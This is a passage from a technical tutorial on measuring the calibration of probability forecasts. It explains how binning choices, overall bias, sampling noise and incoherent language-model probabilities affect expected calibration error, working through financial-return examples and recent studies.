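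Merging regimes can also hide an error. Suppose a forecaster expects a mean return of 0.7% and a volatility of 4.5% every month, when the true values are both twice as high. The probability of a negative return depends only on the ratio of mean to volatility, so the forecast of 43.8% is correct. But the forecaster puts the probability of a crash, defined as a return below −4.5%, at 12.4%, when it is actually 25.6%. The ECE is zero for a negative return and 0.13 for a crash. Someone buying protection against crashes could not detect this error from the ECE for negative returns.

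The next table gives the population values of the measures for the examples in this section. In the six-forecast example from Vaicenavicius and colleagues, "negative return" means a fall. In the crash example, the three regimes are a crash, a smaller fall and a return of zero or more.

| Example | ECE for a negative return | Top-class ECE | Class-wise ECE | Joint ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two regimes, always too pessimistic | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
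| Four regimes, each one calibrated | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Three regimes, six forecasts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Crash hidden by a correct total | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

Joint ECE is never smaller than the ECE of any single or merged regime. For one forecast, the error in a merged event cannot exceed the total probability in the wrong place, and grouping forecasts together can only cancel errors. Class-wise ECE has no such property, and because it is an average it can also dilute a serious error. In the crash example it is 0.09, although the crash itself has an ECE of 0.13, because the regime that the forecaster gets right counts equally. Printing the separate ECE for each regime avoids this. None of the four measures uses the order of the regimes, so mistaking a crash for a small fall counts the same as mistaking it for a large rise. (The ranked probability score, a scoring rule, does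 take the order into account.)

### When the probabilities do not add up

All these examples assume that the forecaster gives one list of probabilities that adds up to 1. Language models often answer each question separately, and their answers may not be consistent with any such list. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured how far the answers of 15 models were from being consistent with one. They drew 50 trading dates from the second half of 2025 and two stocks for each date, for a total of 100 stock-days. The models saw the stock's previous 60 daily returns and forecast the next one. Thresholds at −1, 0 and +1 standard deviations of those 60 returns divided the next return into four bins.

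Four bins can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. Andrews and Sarkar asked about each event in a separate session, so that a model had no access to its other answers. They then treated the answers as prices for bets and calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee whatever the return, with total stakes of at most 1. A set of bets that wins in every case is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a Dutch book is impossible if and only if the probabilities are coherent, meaning that a single distribution over the bins could produce them all.

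In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0 standard deviations, and 0.3833 to one between 0 and +1. These sum to 0.7833, but when asked directly about a return between −1 and +1, the model said 0.8167. A bettor can buy a third of a unit of each narrow event and sell a third of a unit of the wide one. The payouts always cancel, so the bettor keeps a third of the difference, 0.0111. Andrews and Sarkar prove in general that this profit equals the smallest adjustment that would make the answers coherent, measured by the largest change to any one answer. Here, it is enough to raise each narrow probability by 0.0111 and lower the wide one by the same amount.

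The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but the differences in coherence were much easier to detect. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in guaranteed profit and 32 in Brier score.

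The models could differ considerably in quality even though their Brier scores fall in a narrow range, because most of the score comes from the randomness of returns. If daily returns were normal with a mean of zero and constant volatility, a forecaster who gave all 14 events their exact probabilities would still score about 0.205. The score also squares errors, so a probability that is wrong by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the expected score for that event. Some of the models had also been trained on data from after the forecast dates, which could have improved their Brier scores.

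The incoherence depended heavily on how the questions were asked. It nearly disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events at once. It increased when they added a news headline about the company or a remark that the user's gut feeling was "around 70%". Random variation between answers was not the main cause, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five repetitions.

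A model can have more than one ECE for a negative return if its probabilities are inconsistent. Normally, scoring "negative" and scoring "not negative" give the same ECE, because the gaps are the same size with opposite signs. Suppose instead that a model always gives 0.45 when asked whether the return will be negative, and always 0.65 when asked whether it will be zero or higher. If returns are negative in 45% of months, the ECE is zero for the first question and 0.10 for the second. Adding the model's probabilities for a large and a small fall could give a third ECE.

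Incoherence also sets a minimum on ECE before any outcome is known. The two answers imply probabilities of 0.45 and 0.35 for a negative return, and no base rate can be within less than 0.05 of both. Since ECE is never smaller than the overall bias, at least one of the questions must have an ECE of 0.05 or more. That is also the guaranteed profit from betting against the two answers. The same holds for any set of events: the guaranteed profit calculated from a model's average answers is a lower limit on the ECE of at least one event. (The figures that Andrews and Sarkar report average the profits of separate stock-days instead, so they can be higher than this limit.)

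The problem also arises in text classification. Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, gave texts such as customer requests to two models, Jev and Laya, and asked for the probabilities of both broad categories and the specific labels within them. To make the two sets of answers agree, the average share of probability that would have to move between categories was 0.22 to 0.35 for Jev and 0.42 to 0.69 for Laya, depending on the dataset. Even if the category totals had agreed, the probabilities of the labels within them could still have differed. On one dataset, Laya's top-class ECE was 0.046 when it chose directly among the specific labels and 0.124 when Joy combined its answers about the categories with its answers about the labels within each one, even though combining them made the model's choices more accurate.

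Making related forecasts consistent does not by itself make them accurate. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of reconciling related forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Moving the probabilities to the nearest consistent set removed all the contradictions but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Asking a language model without special training to reconcile them also removed the contradictions but made the score 4.0% worse. A model they trained to read the reasoning behind each forecast improved the score most, by 9.3%, and removed 82% to 90% of the inconsistency, depending on the type.

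## How the choice of bins changes the result

The economist's 200 forecasts had an ECE of 0.035 with ten equal-width bins, but have an ECE of 0.015 with five. The forecasts of 0.25 and 0.35 now share the bin from 0.2 to 0.4, which holds 140 months with a mean forecast of 45/140, or 0.3214. Returns were negative in 12 + 33 = 45 of those months, so the observed frequency is also 0.3214 and the gap is zero. Only the 60 forecasts of 0.45 still contribute, adding 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015.

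The forecasts are no better than before. The months with a forecast of 0.25 had two more negative returns than forecast and those with a forecast of 0.35 had two fewer, so the errors cancel when the groups are combined.

We can calculate the calibration error for other bins from the earlier count in months, in which the three groups differed from their forecasts by +2, −2 and +3. When groups share a bin, we add their differences before taking the absolute value. Here any such combination gives a total of 3 months, or a calibration error of 0.015.

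| Equal-width bins | Forecasts that share a bin | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Ten | None | 0.035 |
| Eight, including upper edges | None | 0.035 |
| Eight, including lower edges | 0.25 and 0.35 | 0.015 |
| Six | 0.35 and 0.45 | 0.015 |
| Five | 0.25 and 0.35 | 0.015 |
| One | All three | 0.015 |

The eight-bin result appears twice because 0.25 is on a bin edge. According to *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View*, researchers disagree about the number and placement of bins, but most choose 10, 15 or 20. All three give 0.035 here because the economist's probabilities are 0.1 apart. Forecasts closer together can share a bin even with 20 bins.

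### When ECE is only the overall bias

The value of 0.015 keeps coming up because it is the size of the overall bias, and no choice of bins can produce a lower ECE. To see why, multiply each gap by its bin's share of the forecasts and add the results without dropping the signs:

Σ (n_b / n) × (observed frequency in bin b − mean forecast in bin b) = base rate − mean forecast.

This holds for any bins, because adding up the number of negative returns and the forecasts across bins gives the totals for the whole sample. The right-hand side is the overall bias with its sign reversed, or 0.375 − 0.36 = +0.015 in the running example. ECE drops the signs before adding, so it can't be smaller than the absolute value of the overall bias.

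ECE therefore equals the absolute overall bias in two situations. If all the forecasts are in one bin, the only gap is the difference between the base rate and the mean forecast. If there are several bins but all their gaps have the same sign, dropping the signs doesn't change the size of their weighted average. So a forecaster whose probabilities are all too low, or all too high, has the same ECE whatever the bins.

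Forecasts of negative returns often all fall in a single bin because realistic probabilities vary little. With the typical daily figures used earlier, changing volatility from 0.5% to 2% moved the forecast only from 0.476 to 0.494. All such forecasts are in the bin from 0.4 to 0.5, so the usual ten-bin ECE measures only the overall bias.

A forecaster can be systematically wrong without any effect on ECE if the errors cancel within a bin. Suppose the forecast of a negative return is 0.42 on half the days and 0.48 on the other half, but returns are negative on 48% of the first group and 42% of the second, so the two forecasts are swapped. With ten equal-width bins, both forecasts fall in the same bin, and the ECE is zero because the mean forecast and the base rate are both 0.45. Twenty equal-width bins would give the population ECE of 0.06, because the bin edge at 0.45 separates the two forecasts.

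The case where all the gaps have the same sign matters for models that lean optimistic. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) let language models look up prices, indicators and news for stocks in the S&P 500, then asked them to predict each stock's return over the next 1 to 126 trading days. On 396 test cases with decision dates from May 2025 to June 2026, GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.3 predicted a gain 69% to 70% of the time, but the price rose in 51% of the cases.

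These directional calls come from the sign of a return forecast. The models gave no probabilities, so the size of the overall bias is unknown. A model that assigned every stock a 0.45 probability of a negative return would predict a gain every time, but its overall bias would be only about −0.04. The researchers also kept only cases in which the evidence available on the decision date supported the move that followed.

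According to the published figures, GPT-5.6 got the direction right 78% of the time. Together with the shares of predicted and actual gains, this implies that about 20% of all its calls were predicted gains that turned out to be losses, and only 2% were predicted losses that turned out to be gains. If we treated the calls as probabilities of 0 and 1 for a negative return, the ECE would be 0.22 and the overall bias −0.18, so bias would account for most of the ECE. For a model with such one-sided errors, comparing the mean forecast with the base rate gives most of the information in the ECE, and also the direction of the error.

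The base rate can change between periods. In the data of Guo, Huang and colleagues, gains made up 55% of the cases in the first test period and 49% in each of the next two. If a forecaster's average forecast had stayed the same throughout, its overall bias would have changed by six percentage points. The researchers also trained two smaller models on past cases, which reduced the share of predicted gains from 76% to 55% for one model and from 72% to 54% for the other.

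### Why binning can only lower the population value

In the examples so far, combining groups never increased the ECE. Kumar and colleagues prove that this is true in general when there is unlimited data. Let e(f) be the true frequency of negative returns at forecast f, minus f. Population ECE averages the absolute value of e(f) over all forecasts. Binning averages e(f) within each bin first and takes the absolute value afterwards, and for every bin

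|average of e(f)| ≤ average of |e(f)|.

This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which states that a convex function of an average is never larger than the average of the function. Averaging the inequality over the bins, weighted by each bin's share of the forecasts, shows that the binned value cannot exceed the population ECE. The same holds for squared gaps, since squaring is also convex.

By the same argument, splitting bins into smaller ones never lowers the value. Using more bins can lower it, though, if the new bins don't simply subdivide the old ones. Going from five equal-width bins to ten, or from ten to 20, splits each bin in half, but going from ten to 15 moves some of the edges. Suppose a forecaster says 0.48 when the true frequency is 0.52, and equally often says 0.52 when it is 0.48. Ten bins have an edge at 0.50, which separates the two forecasts and gives 0.04. With 15 bins,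 both forecasts fall in the bin from 0.467 to 0.533, and the errors cancel to zero.

Kumar and colleagues show that for any set of bins, the binned error can be zero while the true error is at least 0.49. Their example spreads the forecasts evenly over a narrow range around 0.5. Within each bin, the event always happens when the forecast is in the lower part and never when it is in the upper part. The boundary between the parts is placed so that the event's frequency in the bin equals the mean forecast, which makes the binned error zero. But each forecast is off by about 0.5, because it is close to 0.5 when the event is either certain or impossible.

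Nixon and colleagues give a version with only two probabilities. Applied to negative returns, the forecast is 0.48 in 450 cases, all of which turn out negative, and 0.42 in 550 cases, none of which do. The ECE is 0.003 with ten equal-width bins but 0.465 when cases are grouped by exact forecast. Cancellation can also hide useful information, in this case that the two forecast values perfectly separate the negative returns from the rest.

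Real forecasters are unlikely to be this strange, and a mild assumption limits how much error the bins can hide. Suppose the true frequency never falls as the forecast rises, and never rises more than twice as fast as the forecast. The error e(f) can then vary by no more than 0.1 across a bin of width 0.1, so ten equal-width bins can hide at most 0.05 of the population ECE. This bound is reassuring for a rain forecaster who uses the whole scale, but much less so for forecasts of a negative return, where 0.05 is more than half the range that the monthly index forecasts covered. The binned figure cannot confirm the assumption, because it contains no information about what happens inside a bin.

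Kumar and colleagues also looked for hidden calibration error in an image classifier tested on ImageNet. They used 20,000 images to correct its probabilities, 5,000 to choose bins with equal numbers of forecasts and 25,000 to measure the remaining error. With 15 bins the error was about 0.02, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that. The main test used the root of the average squared gap, but ordinary ECE also rose with finer bins, whether they were equal-mass or equal-width. On a smaller collection of images, with 8,000 for the measurement, the ECE results were too uncertain to show whether finer bins revealed more error. Part of any such rise can be noise, which grows with the number of bins, so a higher figure from finer bins is not necessarily more accurate.

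### Equal-width or equal-mass bins

Equal-mass bins are an obvious remedy for crowding because they are narrow where forecasts are common. If all of a forecaster's probabilities are between 0.39 and 0.47, ten equal-width bins divide them into only two groups, while ten equal-mass bins divide them into ten, each about 0.01 wide if the forecasts are evenly spread. In the example with forecasts of 0.42 and 0.48, two equal-mass bins are enough to separate them and recover the 0.06.

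Researchers often justify equal-mass bins differently, by pointing out that equal-width bins can be almost empty. Leonte, Huser and Veraart (2026), in *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes*, prefer equal-mass bins because frequencies are hard to estimate from a handful of cases, and *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) does the same for similar reasons. This argument seems weaker for ECE than for some other measures. ECE weights each bin by its share of the forecasts, so a bin with two of the economist's 200 forecasts could add at most 0.01. Near-empty bins do more harm to maximum calibration error, or to an average that weights every bin equally. In *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), which tests image models, an equally weighted average was more sensitive than ECE to the number of bins.

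The best-known evidence for equal-mass bins comes from Nixon and colleagues (2019), who ranked methods for correcting an image classifier's probabilities using 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins, and checked whether the rankings agreed. The average rank correlation was 0.59 for equal-mass bins and 0.37 for equal-width bins, where 1 would mean that the number of bins made no difference to the order. They therefore recommended equal-mass bins, although 0.59 is still far from 1. Other choices made as much difference. The average was 0.60 when they scored all the probabilities in each forecast and 0.36 when they scored only the largest.

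They also compared eight correction methods using 32 versions of the calibration error, which differed in the type of bins and in four other settings. Six methods came first under at least one version. In another experiment, they adjusted a classifier to minimize different versions of the error and then evaluated it with ordinary top-class ECE. On ImageNet, the ECE averaged 0.032 after adjustment with equal-width versions and 0.048 after adjustment with equal-mass versions. Ordinary ECE also uses equal-width bins, so it was lower for corrections made with those bins.

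More recent comparisons give less reason to worry that the choice of bins changes rankings, although none repeats the 2019 test. *KAISEN* (2026) calculates ECE with ten bins of each type for 1,248 combinations of clinical risk models and patient groups. The two sets of values had a rank correlation of 0.96. Equal-mass ECE was slightly higher on average, at 0.076 compared with 0.069. The typical difference was 0.010, but the largest was 0.069, so the two values can differ considerably in an individual case despite the overall agreement.

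Equal-mass bins also have drawbacks. Nixon and colleagues warn that they can become very wide where forecasts are rare. Suppose an economist gives 190 forecasts between 0.40 and 0.48 and ten of 0.25. With ten bins of 20, the ten unusual forecasts share a bin with ten others of 0.40 or a little more. An investor would most want to check the unusual forecasts, but their errors can cancel against errors in the ordinary ones. The bin edges also depend on the sample, so they generally differ between forecasters and between decades.

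### Round numbers, ties and edges

People often state probabilities as round numbers. Linguistic research reviewed in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) finds that listeners treat multiples of five as approximations, so "65%" may mean any nearby value, while "52%" sounds exact. Language models also repeat the same few values when asked how confident they are. Many of their forecasts might be 0.35, 0.40 or 0.45, with few in between.

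The rule for bin edges can change ECE when forecasts fall exactly on an edge. Kumar and colleagues include the upper edge in each bin, so a forecast of exactly 0.40 is grouped with those just below it, while *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View* includes the lower edge, so the same forecast is grouped with those just above. Suppose a model gives a negative outcome a probability of 0.35 in 100 cases, 30 of which turn out negative, and 0.40 in another 100, 45 of which do. Under the first rule, all 200 forecasts share a bin whose mean forecast and observed frequency are both 0.375, so ECE is zero. Under the second, the two groups fall in separate bins with gaps of −0.05 and +0.05, so ECE is 0.05.

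Even a clearly stated rule can fail in software. Computers store most decimals inexactly, and in the usual format 3 × 0.1 comes out slightly larger than 0.3. A program that calculates its edges this way and counts each lower edge as part of its bin will put a forecast of 0.30 in the bin below 0.3, but will correctly put 0.40 in the bin above 0.4. Moving the edges away from round numbers avoids the problem. With edges at 0.325, 0.375, 0.425 and so on, each bin is centered on a multiple of 0.05, and 0.39 and 0.41 fall in the same bin as 0.40.

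Repeated values cause a different problem for equal-mass bins, which may have to split a group of identical forecasts. With ten bins of 20 months, the economist's 40 forecasts of 0.25 fill two bins, the 100 forecasts of 0.35 fill five and the 60 forecasts of 0.45 fill three. The forecasts don't determine which of the 100 months go into which of the five bins, so the ECE can change even when the forecasts and outcomes stay the same. If the negative returns are spread as evenly as possible, the ECE is 0.035. If the order within each group is random, it averages about 0.08. If the file is sorted by forecast and then by outcome, some bins contain only negative returns and others none, and the ECE is 0.365. Software should therefore keep equal forecasts together, even though this makes the bins unequal in size.

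*Rescaling confidence* (2026) measures how much the type of bin matters for language models that state their confidence in answers to exam questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, the stated confidences clustered on a few values, and equal-width and equal-mass ECE differed by as much as 0.037 for the same set of answers, which is more than the economist's entire ECE. On a scale from 0 to 20, the confidences were more evenly spread, and the difference was usually below 0.01.

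When a forecaster uses only a few probabilities, the simplest solution is to group forecasts by their exact value. All forecasts of 0.35 form one group, so errors at different probabilities can't cancel and there are no bin edges to choose. Someone who states only multiples of 0.05 has at most 21 groups, and probably only five or six matter for negative returns. The method does not work for a model that rarely repeats a probability. Rounding such forecasts to the nearest 0.05 before grouping them is the same as using the centered bins described above, so errors within a group can cancel again.

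### Statistical tests and robustness checks

A formal test that groups cases can have the same problem as ECE. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which David Hosmer and Stanley Lemeshow introduced in 1980, checks whether a model's probabilities differ from the outcomes by more than chance would explain. It sorts the cases into groups, usually ten of equal size. For each group, it squares the difference between the actual and expected number of events and divides by the variance of that difference under perfect calibration. It then adds up the results. As with ECE, differences with opposite signs can cancel within a group.

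If the economist had ten times as many forecasts with the same frequencies, three separate groups would give a test statistic of 13.2 and a p-value of 0.004, which is strong evidence of miscalibration. Combining the forecasts of 0.35 and 0.45 into one group would lower the statistic to 5.6 and raise the p-value to 0.06. An analyst who uses the conventional 5% threshold would therefore reject calibration with three groups but not with two.

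Many authors now calculate ECE with several sets of bins to check that their conclusions don't depend on one particular set. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) does this for Laya, the model whose category and label probabilities disagreed in Joy's experiment. It compares the model's published probabilities with those corrected by temperature scaling and by isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases. The ECE values are averages over several groups of cases.

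| Bins | Published | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 equal-width | 0.133 | 0.065 | 0.096 |
| 10 equal-width | 0.143 | 0.073 | 0.108 |
| 15 equal-width | 0.149 | 0.085 | 0.111 |
| 20 equal-width | 0.156 | 0.090 | 0.116 |
| 10 equal-mass | 0.141 | 0.091 | 0.105 |

The methods rank in the same order in every row, so the claim that temperature scaling works best here does not depend on the bins, but its lead over isotonic regression shrinks from 0.035 with ten equal-width bins to 0.014 with ten equal-mass bins. ECE rises from 5 to 10 to 20 bins. It could not have fallen, because each set splits the bins of the one before and the inequality behind Kumar and colleagues' proof also holds within a sample.

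Other recent papers also report results that change little with the number of bins. Li and Tao (2026), in *Evaluator-Dependent Patient-Adaptive ECG Lead-Channel Allocation*, compare two ways of choosing which heart signals to record. On their development data, the difference in ECE between the two was between −0.021 and −0.024 with 5, 10, 15 and 20 bins. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition* (2026) finds that the error is much larger for patients who have a condition than for those who do not, at every bin count it uses between 5 and 50. The rankings in *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* also stayed the same from 20 to 50 bins.

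Such checks are good evidence when the different bins divide the forecasts differently, but they may not do so when the forecasts are crowded together. The daily forecasts between 0.476 and 0.494 all fall in one bin whether there are 5, 10, 15 or 20 equal-width bins. An analyst who tried all four would get the same ECE each time, equal to the absolute overall bias, and might wrongly conclude that it was robust. Printing the number of occupied bins and the overall bias next to each ECE would reveal the problem. Adding an ECE with equal-mass bins, or one grouped by distinct value, would show whether any errors had been cancelling.

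## Bias and noise in small samples

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will rarely have an ECE of zero. Suppose the economist's probabilities of 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45 were exactly right. The 40 months with a forecast of 0.25 would have ten negative returns on average, but any particular set could easily have eight or 13. Because ECE ignores the direction of the gaps, too few negative returns in one group can't make up for too many in another. *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (2026) notes that, with finite data, random outcomes keep ECE above zero even for a classifier that gives every true probability.

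To interpret an ECE, we have to know how large an ECE chance alone would produce. This noise level is the average binned ECE that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would score on the same sample with the same bins.

### How large the noise is

Take one bin with n_b forecasts and a true frequency of q_b. The observed frequency varies around q_b with a standard deviation of √(q_b(1 − q_b)/n_b), and unless the bin is very small, this variation is roughly normal. The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. Multiplying by each bin's share of the forecasts, n_b/n, and adding gives

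noise level ≈ √(2/π) × Σ √(n_b q_b(1 − q_b)) / n.

If B bins hold equal numbers of forecasts and all have a true frequency near q, this simplifies to 0.80 × √(B q(1 − q)/n). Quadrupling the number of forecasts halves the noise, and quadrupling the number of bins doubles it. The table gives the noise level for q = 0.45, a typical probability of a negative return.

| Forecasts | 1 bin | 5 bins | 10 bins | 20 bins |
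|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.089 | 0.126 | 0.178 |
| 250 | 0.025 | 0.056 | 0.079 | 0.112 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.028 | 0.040 | 0.056 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.018 |

The approximation is accurate even in small bins. With ten forecasts in each of ten bins, it gives 0.126, while the exact figure is 0.129. The value of q also has little effect, since using 0.35 would lower every entry by only 4%.

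With ten equally filled bins, a year of daily forecasts (about 250) has a noise level of 0.079, which is about as large as the range of the monthly index forecasts. Only occupied bins contribute to the noise level, so it is 0.025 for the crowded daily forecasts described earlier, which all share one equal-width bin.

In the running example, chance alone would make the number of months with negative returns differ from the forecast by 2.2 on average in the first group, 3.8 in the second and 3.1 in the third. These add up to 9.1 months out of 200, a noise level of 0.045. The actual differences added up to 7 months, or 0.035, so the economist's ECE is lower than a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average on the same forecasts. The ECE is also below the noise level with coarser bins. It was 0.015 against 0.037 with five equal-width bins, and 0.015 against 0.027 with a single bin.

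Published figures can be just as close to the noise. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) measures how the amount of reasoning affects a language model's calibration, with about 40 to 50 usable answers for each amount. One setting had an ECE of 0.050 with a standard deviation of 0.049 across repeated runs, and the paper rightly treats it as indistinguishable from another setting's 0.044. It also calls 40 to 50 answers the minimum for a stable ECE, which seems too low. If a calibrated model gave 45 answers, all with 90% confidence and therefore in one bin, the noise level would still be 0.036.

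### Balancing noise against cancellation

Noise biases ECE upward, while errors that cancel inside a bin bias it downward. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) therefore requires an estimate of ECE to account for both. Using fewer bins reduces the noise bias but lets more errors cancel, so an intermediate number of bins should be best.

Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derived how that number grows with the sample. For B equal-width bins, they proved that the average distance between the binned ECE and the population ECE is at most

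(1 + L)/B + √(2B ln 2 / n).

The first term limits the error missed because of binning, where L is the fastest rate at which the true frequency can change as the forecast changes. The second term limits the noise. Adding bins shrinks the first term and enlarges the second, and their sum is smallest when B grows in proportion to n^(1/3). The bound then shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1/3), so having eight times as many forecasts and using twice as many bins halves the bound. The bound for equal-mass bins is more complicated but has the same rates.

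The proof assumes that the cases are independent, that the forecasts have a continuous distribution, and that L is finite. The running example violates the second assumption because the economist repeats three values. The result gives little guidance on how many bins to use for a given sample. With 200 forecasts and L = 1, the bound is smallest at 13 bins, where it equals 0.45, ten times the noise level of the running example. Because empty bins add no noise, a forecaster whose probabilities all lie between 0.39 and 0.47 can be assessed with much narrower bins than one who uses the whole scale.

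### How many forecasts it takes to detect an error

Formulas like these bound the bias, but Roelofs and colleagues measured it by simulation. They took ten sets of predictions by image classifiers and fitted two curves to each set, one for how often the classifier gave each level of confidence and one for how often it was right at that level. The two curves determine the true calibration error exactly. They then drew artificial samples from the curves, estimated the error in each and averaged the estimates over 1,000 samples. The bias is the difference between this average and the true error. They measured error as the root of the average squared gap, so their percentages do not translate exactly into ordinary ECE.

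The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models and shrank as the true error grew. With 250 forecasts in ten equal bins, the observed frequency in each bin has a standard deviation of about 0.10. Ordinary ECE then averages 0.08 when the true gap is zero in every bin and about 0.12 when it is 0.10, so the bias falls from 0.08 to about 0.02. It falls because noise moves most of the larger gaps up or down without changing their sign, and so largely averages out. Subtracting the 0.08 noise level from ECE would therefore overcorrect, turning 0.12 into 0.04 when the true value is 0.10.

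Roelofs and colleagues found that, in samples of 200, a measured calibration error of 12% could come from a true error of either 5% or 8%, depending on how the forecasts were distributed. Even with 5,000 cases, the estimate for a perfectly calibrated model could be off by two percentage points.

They also tested how often an analyst would detect real miscalibration while wrongly flagging a calibrated model only 5% of the time, using forecasts spread evenly over the whole scale. Detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 cases. With fewer than 500 cases, they could reliably detect only errors above 10%.

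Collecting ten thousand monthly forecasts would take 833 years. An analyst with a few hundred can run an easier test, such as whether the mean forecast differs from the base rate. Detecting an overall bias of two percentage points 80% of the time takes about 4,900 independent forecasts, while detecting a bias of ten points takes about 200. This test is easier because it does not split the data across several bins, but it would miss overestimates and underestimates that cancel out.

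### Correcting the squared error

Squared gaps are easier to correct than absolute ones. On average, the squared gap in a bin equals the true squared gap plus the sampling variance of the observed frequency, q_b(1 − q_b)/n_b. We can estimate this variance from the outcomes and subtract it.

Meteorologists have studied this bias in the calibration part of the Brier score. Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, showed that the standard estimate is too high and proposed a correction. Bröcker (2012), in *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts through decomposition of the empirical score*, pointed out that the uncorrected estimates make recalibration look more promising than it is, because part of the error it seems able to remove is noise.

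The calculation has four steps:

1. Square the gap in each bin.
2. Estimate the noise in that bin as o_b(1 − o_b)/(n_b − 1), where o_b is the observed frequency. Dividing by n_b − 1 instead of n_b makes up for the fact that o_b(1 − o_b) is slightly too small on average.
3. Subtract the noise from the squared gap.
4. Multiply by the bin's share of the forecasts and add.

| Forecast | Squared gap | Noise | Difference | Share of forecasts | Contribution |
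|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0025 | 0.30 × 0.70 / 39 = 0.0054 | −0.0029 | 0.20 | −0.0006 |
| 0.35 | 0.0004 | 0.33 × 0.67 / 99 = 0.0022 | −0.0018 | 0.50 | −0.0009 |
| 0.45 | 0.0025 | 0.50 × 0.50 / 59 = 0.0042 | −0.0017 | 0.30 | −0.0005 |
| All | | | | 1.00 | **−0.0020** |

The noise exceeds the squared gap in every group, so the economist's record shows no miscalibration. With ten times as many forecasts and the same frequencies, the corrected value would be +0.0011. Its square root is 0.033, close to the uncorrected 0.038.

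A calibrated forecaster's true squared calibration error is zero, so an unbiased estimate of it has to be negative in some samples to average zero. An analyst can report a negative estimate as zero for a single forecaster. Keeping negative values is better when averaging over many forecasters or periods, because replacing them with zeros would bring back the upward bias.

Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, tested the correction on artificial forecasts whose true squared error was 0.034. In 100 samples of 250 forecasts, the standard estimate was too high by 0.0032 on average. The corrected one was too low by 0.0012, which is about what chance would produce in 100 samples. Siegert also applied it to ten years of daily forecasts of whether the temperature in Dresden would be more than 5°C above its seasonal norm. The squared error fell from 0.00091 to 0.00041,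 so more than half of the apparent miscalibration was noise, even with over 3,600 forecasts. (For a well-calibrated forecaster there is little else to measure.)

The correction also reduces the amount of data that fine bins need. Kumar and colleagues proved that the number of cases needed to estimate the squared error to within half its value grows in proportion to B without the correction and to √B with it. Going from ten bins to 100 therefore takes about three times as much data instead of ten times. The correction doesn't remove the cancellation inside bins, and it can't correct a bin with a single forecast because the denominator is zero.

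### Corrections for absolute gaps

Ordinary ECE has no equally simple correction, because its bias depends on the true gaps, which are unknown. Kumar and colleagues proposed a heuristic correction that worked well in their experiments, but they had no proof that it works in general.

Berta and colleagues avoid the upward bias by splitting the data. In a simple binned version, the analyst uses one part only to judge whether the forecasts in each bin are too low or too high. In the other part, the analyst subtracts each forecast from its outcome, reverses the sign in bins where forecasts seemed too high, and averages the results. For a calibrated forecaster, the signs are arbitrary and the result is zero on average. For a miscalibrated one, choosing a wrong sign lowers the estimate, but usually only slightly, because wrong signs are most likely where the gap is small. Splitting also leaves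 fewer cases in each part, which is a serious drawback with 200 months.

Roelofs and colleagues used the data to set the number of bins. Their monotonic sweep starts with two equal-mass bins and adds one at a time until the observed frequency in some bin is lower than in the bin before it. The sweep then goes back to the previous number of bins and calculates the error from those. The reasoning is that, with a sensible model, the true frequency of the outcome should not fall as the forecast rises, so a fall is probably noise and a sign that the bins are too small.

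In their simulations, the sweep had the smallest bias for realistic, miscalibrated classifiers. They also used the sweep and standard ECE to choose among three methods of correcting a classifier's probabilities. The sweep led to the same choice as an estimate of the true error for seven of ten classifiers, and standard ECE did for three. For perfectly calibrated models, the debiased estimate was less biased than the sweep. The best number of bins for these models was four or fewer, and the sweep usually used too many. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the sweep for all its calibration measurements.

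The sweep does not help in the running example, because the observed frequencies rise from 0.30 to 0.33 to 0.50. If it keeps equal forecasts together, it ends with three groups and an ECE of 0.035. A more serious problem is the assumption that frequencies rise with forecasts. The forecaster described earlier, whose 0.42 and 0.48 were the wrong way round, would have frequencies of 0.48 and 0.42 in the first two bins. The sweep would treat this fall as noise, return to a single bin and give an ECE of zero, however many forecasts there were. The assumption is reasonable for a classifier tested on the kind of images it was trained on, but much less safe for forecasts of the sign of a return, which often contain little or no real information.

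### Simulating a calibrated forecaster

The noise level is an average, and a sample can be well above it by chance. To judge a particular ECE, we need the whole distribution of values that a calibrated forecaster would get. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) describes a method called consistency sampling, which generates this distribution from the forecasts themselves. In its simplest form:

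1. Keep all the forecasts as they are.
2. For each month, draw an artificial outcome that is negative with exactly the forecast probability.
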